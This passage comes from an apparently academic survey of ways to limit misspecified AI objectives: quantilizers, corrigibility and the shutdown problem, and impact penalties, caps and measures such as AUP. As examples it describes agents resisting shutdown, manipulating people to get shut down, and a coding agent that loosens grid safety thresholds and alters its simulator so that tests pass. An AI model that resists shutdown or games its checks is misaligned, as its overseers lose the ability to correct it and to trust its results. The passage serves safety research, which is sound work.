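Turner also asked where a safe base distribution would come from. Taylor suggested learning it from people, which is probably easier than learning their values. But the bound uses the learned distribution, not the true one, and rare disasters are hard to learn accurately. If the learned distribution gives crash plans a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, the bound at q = 0.01 rises from 0.01% to 1%. Turner also asked how designers could tell whether a distribution is safe without a definition of catastrophe, which he thought required an understanding of impact. The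 bound doesn't need such a definition, but choosing q does, because someone has to judge how often the base actions end in disaster.

His other doubt was about an agent that is already powerful, since more of its possible plans could be catastrophic. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose a catastrophic plan up to 10% of the time if one plan in a thousand in the base distribution is catastrophic, and every time if one in a hundred is.

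MIRI's summary offers a partial answer. Seizing resources, or handing the work to an unrestricted maximizer, would be bizarre behaviour for a person and so would have a low base probability. This works best when the agent has roughly human abilities. If it has abilities that no person has, designers would have to guess how people would use them, because there is no record to draw on. Quantilizers avoid the main weakness of value learning, but they protect least well against the highly capable agents that worried Turner.

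### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Corrigibility deals with a wrong objective by keeping people able to fix it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and keeps its programmers able to correct it even as it changes itself or builds other systems. Most objectives give an agent reasons to resist correction, because it usually achieves less if someone switches it off or changes its goal. Nayebi (2026), who builds corrigibility into a ranked set of objectives, describes it as a more "universally neutral" target than human values as a whole.

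Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted an objective under which the agent

1. shuts down when someone presses the button;
2. does not try to prevent the press;
3. does not try to bring it about;
4. makes sure that any systems it builds also obey the button;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Requirements 2 and 3 are in tension. Suppose the agent expects to get 10 points if it keeps running. If it would get fewer by shutting down, it has a reason to block the button, and if it would get more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference* makes the two equal by giving the agent, on shutdown, the points it would have expected to get by continuing.

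Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this approach and found that it fails in other ways. Because the agent gets the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button, it acts as if nobody ever will. It therefore won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to make the machines it builds obey a shutdown command.

The compensation also rewards strange behaviour. In their example, an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses its own button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent earns 10. The compensation for a press then rises to 10 as well, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

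A value-learning agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to obey an order to shut down, because it can treat the order as evidence that its plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a result of this kind in a model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this result can fail to hold if the agent's program contains a mistake.

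In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 point to the person. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent reads the −50 as +54. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it believes the action is worth at least 2. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than they could gain in any game. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to use it.

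If the agent is hard-coded to obey the shutdown command, the person can earn 0.9 points on average. But if the agent can also find a way around the button, the person can expect to lose again.

The agent's willingness to shut down depends on its having learned values properly, so the shutdown button can fail when value learning fails, which is when people need it most. Carey recommended a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent would also need a reason to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey thought such a system quite feasible but did not build one.

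Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, went further by constructing a safety layer for agents that maximize a score. Holtman proved that the layer meets all five requirements in a mathematical model, provided nothing in the agent's surroundings is strong enough to break it. The running example is a car factory whose agent earns more from petrol cars until the public decides to ban them. Without the layer, the agent uses some of its capacity to lobby for a delay to the ban. Holtman also mentions later work that describes an agent that meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like.

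### When correction comes too late

Turner had a different objection to corrigibility. He pointed out that an agent that "moves too quickly" could leave people unable to correct it, even if it never resists. Like the factory robot with the faulty reward function, it might accept the correction only after the damage was done. He made an exception for the researcher Paul Christiano's broader idea of corrigibility. Despite his objection, Turner was excited about corrigibility because he suspected it had a simple core principle, though he could not say what it was.

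Holtman conceded much the same point, writing that discovering a loophole in an agent's objective "might not always be a survivable event". The paper therefore recommends combining corrigibility with the safest objective designers can write. An impact limit would fit this combination because it restricts what the agent does before anyone notices a problem.

Some versions of corrigibility try to address early harm. *Human Control* (2023) defines a property called shutdown instructability and proves that an agent with this property avoids harming the user and shuts down appropriately. An agent that does serious damage before anyone can stop it therefore lacks the property. This answers Turner's objection by definition, but designers still have to build an agent that meets the definition.

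Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggests giving an AI the goal of being shut down. The goal works as a tripwire, because an AI that works out how to escape human control will use that ability to switch itself off. The danger, which Soares and colleagues had raised, is that an AI that cannot reach its own shutdown button will manipulate or threaten people until they press it. Goldstein argues that this is less serious than it looks. If that is right, the tripwire would limit the damage from a loss of control without requiring knowledge of what people value. It would not prevent harm that the AI causes while pursuing shutdown.

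### Agents with no stake in how long they run

Unfinished tasks already lead some frontier language models to resist being shut down. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of AI agents' behaviour into shutdown tests, cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish showing this.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents so that they have little reason to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the agent should have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. It may prefer one way of spending ten minutes to another, but it has no preference between running for ten minutes and running for twenty. The hope is that this indifference will keep the agent from going out of its way to delay a shutdown.

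Thornley and co-authors developed a training method for this, and Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested it in 2026 on deep reinforcement learning agents in small grid worlds. The agents collect coins and can make a game last longer by stepping on a button. An ordinary agent would learn to press the button every time, since a longer game offers more coins. The method reduces the agent's reward when it keeps choosing games of the same length, so it learns to vary the length.

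Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available game length. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects compared with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Suppose a short game offers up to 3 coins and a long one up to 8. An agent with perfect scores would choose each length half the time, and would collect all 3 coins in the short games and all 8 in the long ones. The trained agents came close to perfect scores on both measures.

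This part of the training uses no information about human values, so a mistake about what people want need not make the agent resist shutdown. POST therefore depends less on value learning than the agents in Carey's game do. Dung and Mai suggest keeping POST in reserve, so that developers can switch to it if resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem. However, the evidence comes from grid worlds and concerns only how long the agent runs. Within a game of any given length, a POST agent still pursues its objective as hard as it can. It will break a vase if that lets it collect one more coin before the game ends.

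## How can limiting impact make a wrong objective less dangerous?

A wrong objective can do its worst damage to things it leaves out. An agent that wants more of one thing needs materials, money, space or attention to get it, and it can take them from whatever its objective doesn't cover. An impact limit is supposed to stop the agent from doing this.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

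*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this idea into a mathematical model. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and people are better off when any of them rises. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they cannot all be high at once. The designers give a robot an objective that rewards only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world until its score approaches the highest feasible value.

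One example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four values. User attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of these values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and quality.

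Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.5 each, and nothing can fall below zero. If the system treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it passes through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue, quality | Diversity, well-being | Score on the objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 6.5 each | 2 | 15 |
| Spare attention used up | 2.8 each | 6.5 each | 5.6 | 18.6 |
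| Even split | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Objective maximized | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while true utility climbs to 20 and then falls below its starting point. Designers who checked the system at any of the first three stages would have seen only improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own version of the example, and users ended up worse off whichever two attributes the designers rewarded.

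They proved that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher. This may be tolerable if the minimum is, as it more or less is in the table.

Their main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. Suppose the robot's objective omits at least one attribute and always rewards more of the others. For any level of utility u, however low, the robot will eventually push utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such objective and every u if and only if, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, this condition means that a large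 enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad.

The condition fails if people would accept an endless exchange of one good for another. If they always valued a unit of income as much as a unit of clean air, and each unit of income always used up one unit of clean air, a robot could convert air into income forever without making them worse off. Most people would stop accepting the exchange at some point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that diminishing returns of this kind are enough for the theorem to hold, given some conditions on how the attributes combine.

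The result holds however the robot searches for improvements, but it requires that the robot can optimize its objective to the limit and that the objective always rewards more. The theorem would not cover a robot whose objective was fully satisfied by ten paperclips, although that robot might still do a lot of damage to make sure it had ten.

### Holding everything else fixed

Now suppose the robot has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Write s_J for the attributes that the objective mentions, s_K for the rest, and s_K⁰ for the starting values of the rest. Let the objective be

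Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰),

which is the true utility U with the unmentioned attributes frozen. In any state the robot can now reach, s_K equals s_K⁰, so Ũ and U are the same number. Every gain on the objective is therefore a real gain, and the robot cannot overshoot.

In the ranking example, the limited system stops at the second row of the table. It can use up the spare attention, but it can't take any from diversity or well-being. True utility settles at 18.6, below the maximum of 20 but above both its starting value and the result without a limit.

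This proof assumes that the objective is incomplete but right about the attributes it mentions. An objective may also be wrong in other ways. Suppose the designers mistakenly count revenue ten times as heavily as quality. From the second row, the limited system would raise revenue to about 3.9 and let quality fall to 0.4. True utility would drop by about 1.3, but diversity and well-being would stay at 6.5. The limit leaves the mistake in place but confines the harm to the attributes the objective mentions, which is roughly what a safeguard against catastrophe has to do.

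A harder problem is that the robot has to hold fixed a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes", as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put it. If the designers could list the attributes, they could put them in the objective. Existing impact measures try to avoid needing a list by limiting changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult to do robustly.

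The model also supports combining an impact limit with human correction. Suppose people can replace the objective at regular intervals but the robot has no impact limit. In the worst case, it ruins an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can react, so the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. If the robot must leave unmentioned attributes unchanged between corrections, people can do much better by naming, at each step, the attribute where extra resources would help most and the one where they would help least, and letting the robot trade between those two.

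Starting from the first row of the table, the system might balance revenue against diversity, which brings both to about 5.3. Balancing quality against well-being then brings those two to about 4.7. Two more rounds bring all four to 5, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, given diminishing returns, this procedure converges to the best feasible state in general. The procedure only works if the system lets people keep changing its objective, so it also relies on corrigibility.

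### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that writing an objective good enough to make limits unnecessary would take an impractical amount of information for a very capable agent. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent produced them. These objectives are attractive because designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

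In one example, a utility company gives a coding agent the software that manages an energy grid. The objective rewards the agent for reducing power outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that typed at random would have done little harm, because its changes would almost never have been accepted. Forbidding these two tricks would leave the agent other ways to raise its score.

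The theorem puts a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here r* is what the designers want, r̂ is the objective they give the agent, and I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits r̂ carries about r*. V† is the level of performance below which the result counts as catastrophic. V̄ is the average true value that a capable agent achieves when it maximizes the best objective anyone could pick without information about r* or the environment, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that value. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It is applied here to two weighted coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

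The factor 1/p appears because the designers do not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The objective therefore has to rank many good outcomes above the bad ones, so that the best-scoring outcome within reach is a good one. Giving a high score to a single good outcome isn't enough, since the agent may be unable to reach it.

The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and no single outcome can be attained with a probability above one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Modern AI developers handle far more data than that. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes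 are, which they illustrate but do not measure.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, whereas in reality someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extended the result to outcomes that fall into groups, where the agent can generalize perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, because the outcomes in a group may all be attainable or unattainable together. A defender of value learning would object that this doesn't cover more realistic kinds of generalization, which they leave to future work.

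If designers can't specify a safe objective, they can limit the agent instead. Marklund and colleagues modelled this with an agent that balances its objective against a penalty for departing from a harmless default way of behaving. They proved that however few bits of information the designers can supply, some pairing of an objective with a strength of the limit does better than the default. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because the agent's capability must be neither too great nor too small. The proof shows that such a pair exists, but not how to find it. The penalty also limits the agent's behaviour, as a quantilizer does, rather than its effects on the world, so the result supports limiting flawed agents in general more than it supports impact measures in particular.

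In November 2026, the same three researchers revisited what counts as a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they call the standard used in an early version of their other paper problematic because it relied on guesses about what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. The definition of catastrophe affects how the information bound is interpreted but not its proof.

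The new definition uses two reference points. Baseline value, V∅, is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is how well they go if the world follows a very simple course that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a random rearrangement at every step. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥).

A robot that knocks over a vase does harm because it lowers V slightly below V∅, but η is tiny. If an agent undoes everything people have built, η is close to 1.

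The definition makes sense only if V∅ is higher than V⊥, which the three researchers proved for a toy world. This world is a 48-by-48 grid with one most desirable square and one least desirable square. People have already moved the world close to the most desirable square and keep moving it closer. The baseline value, V∅, is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is zero, because a course unrelated to people's preferences is as likely to bring the world near the least desirable square as the most desirable one.

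The grid world gives a numerical example of Amodei and colleagues' point that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. An agent that has little effect on the world's present state, or on where people are taking it, cannot bring V far below V∅, even if nobody tells it what people value. The argument is weaker if the world is already heading for disaster.

### Penalties, caps and overvalued plans

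So far the limit has been perfect, but a real one needs a strength. Suppose an agent can choose between doing nothing, a modest plan that scores 10 on its objective with an impact of 2, and a drastic plan that scores 100 with an impact of 50. An impact penalty with weight μ gives these totals:

| Plan | Score | Impact | Total at μ = 1 | Total at μ = 3 | Total at μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
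| Modest | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Drastic | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 | −200 |

At a weight μ of 1 the agent picks the drastic plan, at 3 the modest one, and at 6 it does nothing. The modest plan beats the drastic one when 10 − 2μ is greater than 100 − 50μ, or when μ is above 90/48 = 1.875. It beats doing nothing when μ is below 5. At any weight between 1.875 and 5, the agent therefore prefers the modest plan and isn't straining against its penalty. *Reframing Impact* compares this to water flowing downhill.

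Now suppose the objective wrongly scores the drastic plan at 1,000. The modest plan beats the drastic one only if μ is above 990/48, or about 20.6, but it beats doing nothing only if μ is below 5, so no weight makes the agent choose it. Below a weight of 20 the agent chooses the drastic plan, and above 20 it does nothing. The range of weights that select the modest plan disappears once the objective scores the drastic plan at 250, because the drastic plan then earns 5 points per unit of impact, the same as the modest one.

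An impact cap avoids this problem. A cap of 10 rules out the drastic plan whether the objective scores it at 100, 1,000 or a billion, so the agent picks the modest plan each time. The cap depends on the impact measure being right about both plans, but not on how the objective scores the drastic one.

In an exchange with Turner, the LessWrong user Vaniver argued that telling an AI to score high on a goal and low on a cost works only if the designers have specified both correctly. Turner asked why a correct cost would not be enough. Vaniver replied that the goal might greatly overvalue some option. The AI would then accept a large cost that it had estimated correctly, because it wrongly expected an even larger gain.

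The objection is sound for a penalty with a fixed weight, as in the version of the example with a score of 1,000. If the measure works through a penalty, the objection contradicts Turner's claim to need no assumptions about the objective. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, an essay responding to Turner's sequence, is also "quite skeptical" of using impact measures this way.

Turner nevertheless prefers penalties to caps. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020, posted as TurnTrout), he compared the two by asking which plans an agent chooses as its designers gradually loosen its limit. He found that catastrophic plans tend to come later in this sequence under penalties, and that penalties capture diminishing returns. He also mentioned computational and theoretical reasons for his preference but did not explain them.

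A penalty has an advantage over a cap if, for example, the harmful plan scores 11 and has an impact of 8. A cap of 10 allows that plan. The agent then chooses it over the modest plan for one extra point, because nothing rewards it for staying further below the cap. A penalty with a weight of 3 gives the harmful plan a total of −13 and the modest plan 4, so the agent chooses the modest plan. Any weight between about 0.17 and 5 would lead to the same choice, whereas a cap would have to be at least 2 and below 8.

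Turner proved a general version of this. Any plan that an agent would choose under some penalty weight, it would also choose under some cap, and the plans come up in the same order as the penalty or cap loosens. Some plans chosen under a cap are never chosen under a penalty, because a penalized agent skips plans that gain too little for their impact. So if loosening a cap leads to a certain reasonable plan before any catastrophe, loosening a penalty will not lead to a catastrophe before that plan either. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the penalized agent ever chooses the reasonable plan. When the objective scores the drastic plan at 1,000, the penalized agent skips the modest plan.

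The safer kind of limit therefore depends on which mistake is more likely. A cap protects against an objective that vastly overvalues a drastic plan, and a penalty protects against a cap that is too high. Designers can also use both. A penalty weight of 3 with a cap of 10 selects the modest plan in all three cases.

In the comments on Turner's post, Donald Hobson also argued for a cap, imagining a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Turner answered that he had assumed utility lies between 0 and 1. That assumption excludes Hobson's plan, but how the designers impose the bound matters. If they divide every score by 1,000, the drastic plan scores 1 and the modest plan 0.01. All the thresholds shrink by the same factor, so still no weight selects the modest plan. If they instead cut off every score at 10, the two plans tie on the objective, and any positive weight below 5 selects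 the modest one.

A bound on the objective's score helps only if an acceptable plan can achieve a good share of the maximum, as Armstrong and Levinstein required of their agent's goal. To set the bound, the designers have to know roughly what score a satisfactory result would get.

### Setting the strength with four numbers

Turner's main result in the TurnTrout post makes this requirement precise. He writes the penalized score of a plan as

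utility − impact / R,

where R is the permitted level of impact. It is the reciprocal of the weight, so a larger R makes the agent more daring. A plan with higher utility and higher impact overtakes another when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. When R is small enough, the agent picks the best plan among those with the least impact, which usually means doing nothing. When R is large enough, it behaves like an ordinary maximizer.

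The designers want to know that satisfactory plans come up well before catastrophes as R rises. If utility lies between 0 and 1, they can work this out from four numbers:

- the highest impact of any satisfactory plan worth considering;
- the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan;
- the lowest utility that counts as satisfactory;
- the highest utility that a satisfactory plan reaches.

Suppose satisfactory plans have an impact of at most 1 and a utility between 0.4 and 0.7, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. The best satisfactory plan has at least 0.3 more utility than any unsatisfactory plan that scores below 0.4, and at most 1 more unit of impact, so the agent prefers it to all of those plans by the time R reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe has at most 1 more unit of utility than doing nothing, and its impact is at least 10, so the agent won't choose one until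 R reaches 10. This gives the designers a threefold margin between the R they need and the R at which a catastrophe becomes possible.

They can do better by comparing the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan instead of with doing nothing. The catastrophe then gains at most 0.6 for at least 9 extra units of impact, so R has to reach 15 before the gain offsets the penalty, and the margin is a factor of 4.5. Penalty weights from about 0.07 to 0.3 would be safe and useful.

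This partly answers Vaniver. The designers don't need to know which catastrophes the objective overvalues, or by how much, because the calculation already assumes that a catastrophe scores the maximum of 1. They also don't need a list of the agent's possible plans. But two of the four numbers are scores on the faulty objective, so the method assumes that the objective gives satisfactory plans a decent share of the maximum.

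The three-plan example shows what happens when that fails. Catastrophic impact is 25 times satisfactory impact in both versions. When the drastic plan scores 100, the modest plan reaches a tenth of the maximum, and the simpler calculation gives a margin of about 25 × 0.1, or 2.5. If the drastic plan scores 1,000 instead, the modest plan reaches only a hundredth, and the margin falls to 0.25. Because this is below 1, the calculation correctly offers no assurance.

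Turner recommends starting with a very small R and raising it slowly until the agent does something useful. In the original example, the agent does nothing until R reaches 0.2, chooses the modest plan from there to about 0.53, and then switches to the drastic plan. Designers who doubled R at each step could not miss the modest plan, because the upper end of its range is about 2.7 times the lower end. If they tripled R, they might jump from 0.19 to 0.57 and skip the modest plan.

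Even a wide margin does not establish a safe starting value for R. Turner illustrates this with a puzzle about a team that has proved a twofold margin and plans to begin at R = 1. Nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe. The margin is only a ratio, so one unit on the team's impact measure might already be enough for a catastrophe. Turner suggests starting R at the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time.

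Loosening the limit gradually cannot replace the four-number check. If the drastic plan scores 1,000 on the objective, the agent does nothing until R reaches 0.05 and then goes directly to the drastic plan, so nothing before the catastrophe would show that the limit was too loose. Slowly raising a cap would be safer here, because the modest plan becomes available when the cap reaches 2 and the drastic plan only when it reaches 50.

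Turner acknowledges that estimates of the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impact will be informal. He still thinks making them is an improvement, because designers would at least be arguing about the right quantity instead of hoping that the penalty is "severe enough".

### Ranking low impact above the task

Another way to keep a large reward from buying a large impact is to rank the two. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

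1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact.
5. Do the task.

The impact objective is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything. The agent maximizes the weighted sum

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the weights fall from α₁ to α₅. A weighted sum normally permits trade-offs, so Nayebi makes the gaps between the weights large enough to rule them out. There are three conditions:

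- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

B is the largest absolute value that the task utility can have. The number c lies between −1 and 0, and |c| is best read as the smallest impact penalty that the agent must not be able to outweigh. The last condition ranks impact above the task. The worst and best task results differ by at most 2B, so if |c| × α₄ is larger than 2B × α₅, no task result can outweigh the impact penalty.

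If B is 10, |c| is 0.1 and α₅ is 1, then α₄ must be above 200. Suppose the designers set it to 201, but the task utility can actually reach 1,000. An action with a penalty of 0.1 then loses 20.1 points for impact and could gain up to 2,000 on the task. This is Vaniver's objection again. Nayebi answers it by assuming that the bound B exists, and says that designers can cut off or rescale the task utility to fit one.

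Rescaling is enough here, although it wasn't for Turner's penalty, because Nayebi does not ask the agent to trade task performance against impact. Once the conditions hold, the best policy incurs no impact penalty and does the task only as well as that allows. This strict ranking rules out some useful plans. An agent choosing among the three plans would do nothing, since even the modest plan has some impact.

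Nayebi proved that, with these weights, an agent in a one-step game waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has no measured impact. Another theorem shows that if the agent has learned the five objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors, and it shrinks as the weights satisfy the conditions by a wider margin. For impact, the margin is |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is only 0.1 in the example above. Weights that barely satisfy the conditions, as these do, leave almost no room for error.

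The version for agents that act over many steps is much more restrictive than it looks. It requires each margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, where γ is the discount factor. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄, so the sum is more than four times α₄, but the margin for impact is smaller than α₄. The requirement can therefore be met only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would count a reward one step away at less than a ninth of its value, whereas the robot that fetched the parcel had a γ of 0.9.

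Nayebi lists the fixed gaps between the weights as a limitation and suggests widening them automatically as γ approaches 1. Wider gaps would not fix this theorem, because larger weights increase both the sum and the margins. The one-step results do not depend on γ, so they still show that a ranking can put low impact ahead of any bounded task, whatever the task rewards.

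## How can impact be measured without knowing what people value?

Penalties, caps and rankings all need a number for impact. For this number to stay useful when value learning fails, designers have to compute it without a list of what people care about. Researchers first compared the state of the world with and without the agent, then which states remain reachable, and then which goals remain achievable.

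### Comparing worlds with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein defined impact as the difference between a world in which the AI runs and a world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. To make the second world a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has low impact if the future it predicts given that the signal gets through looks much like the future it predicts given that the signal is blocked.

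No AI could pass this test if it were applied literally, because running a computer moves atoms and small disturbances grow. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. The voter changes sides, and Alice wins a very close election that Bob would have won. Armstrong and Levinstein did not want to count this as high impact, since many minor events could have swung such an election. They therefore compare how probable each outcome was before it happened. If nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, Alice's chance of winning is about the same with either breakfast, and the measured impact is close to zero.

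To leave out the atoms, they describe each possible world w by a list of variables, V_w. Their suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. One version of the measure is then

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

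which is the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. Nobody has to care about these variables. The hope is that with millions or billions of them, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. They don't need careful definitions either. The stock exchange could simply be the signal on a particular wire, provided it is the same wire in both worlds. But designers do have to leave out anything tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption.

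Taking the maximum can make R tiny even when the AI has a clear effect. Suppose there are 30 independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the AI never runs. Each of the roughly one billion combinations then has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one variable to be 1, half the combinations become twice as likely and the other half become impossible, but R, the largest of these changes in probability, is only about one in a billion. The AI would have to fix 29 of the 30 variables before R reached about 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for softer versions of the formula, and adding up the sizes of the changes would work better here, because half the total is 0.5 as soon as the AI fixes a single variable.

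They also suggested replacing the variables with a large set of utility functions, which are rules for scoring how good a world is. Leaving out some refinements, this version is

R = max over u′ of |E(u′ | X) − E(u′ | ¬X)|,

where E is the expected score. The AI has low impact if turning it on makes little difference to any of the scores. This comes close to the later idea of tracking many goals at once, but it measures how well the world actually satisfies each goal, whereas AUP measures how well the agent could satisfy it.

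The main practical difficulty is choosing the variables. As Krakovna and colleagues argued, this often takes a lot of human input, much like listing forbidden effects. Comparing variables also doesn't separate lasting damage from temporary change. If one variable records whether a vase is standing on the floor, its value changes the same way whether a robot puts the vase on a shelf or smashes it.

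Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that news of an AI doing something useful might spread and influence economic policy, philosophy and later AI development. If the AI could predict this, every useful action would have a high impact, and no penalty weight would allow useful work without also allowing dangerous work. They proposed exempting a specific output, such as a message to the designers, from the measure, but the message could still be dangerous.

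### Counting the states that remain within reach

Krakovna and colleagues' measures depend on how hard it is to get from one state to another. They define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get there and γ_r is a discount factor. With γ_r = 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95. With γ_r = 1, distance stops mattering, and reachability is simply the probability of ever arriving.

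The simplest penalty based on this idea is 1 − Reach(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ the baseline. It distinguishes the shelved vase from the smashed one, because the robot can put the shelved vase back on the floor. But the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so once a robot has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the other 99.

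The same fault appears in a small puzzle in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. But the agent can't restore the exact starting state on the longer route either, because it ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. Both routes incur the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

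Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over x of max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states. The formula averages the loss in reachability of each state x compared with the baseline, counting gains as zero. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it now receives a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right.

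Suppose that the only things in a room that can change are some vases, each either intact or broken. If we ignore the robot's position and set γ_r = 1, breaking one vase makes half of all the states unreachable, so the measure is 0.5. Breaking a second removes half of the remaining reachable states, which raises the measure to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. The robot now has a reason to stop after the first vase, but this reason weakens quickly. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001, and the next 90 together add no more than that.

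Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, since people care much more about reaching some of them. They acknowledged that the exact measure is impractical outside small grid worlds, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other. A room with only 30 objects, each with two possible conditions, has about a billion states and about 10¹⁸ pairs of states. They proposed using a set of representative states instead.

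### How AUP computes its penalty

AUP replaces the states with goals. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each state has a goal that rewards the agent for reaching it, and only losses count. A smaller set of goals can still capture many kinds of impact because many goals depend on the same things. As Turner and colleagues pointed out, spilling paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor.

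The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of auxiliary goals, R₁ to Rₙ. The correct goal does not have to be among them.
2. Learn the Q-value of every action for each auxiliary goal.
3. For each action a, compare its Q-value on each goal with the Q-value of doing nothing, written ∅.
4. Add up the absolute differences.
5. Divide the sum by a scale, such as the total of the Q-values for doing nothing.
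6. Multiply by the penalty weight, here called λ, and subtract the result from the task reward.

In symbols, the agent maximizes

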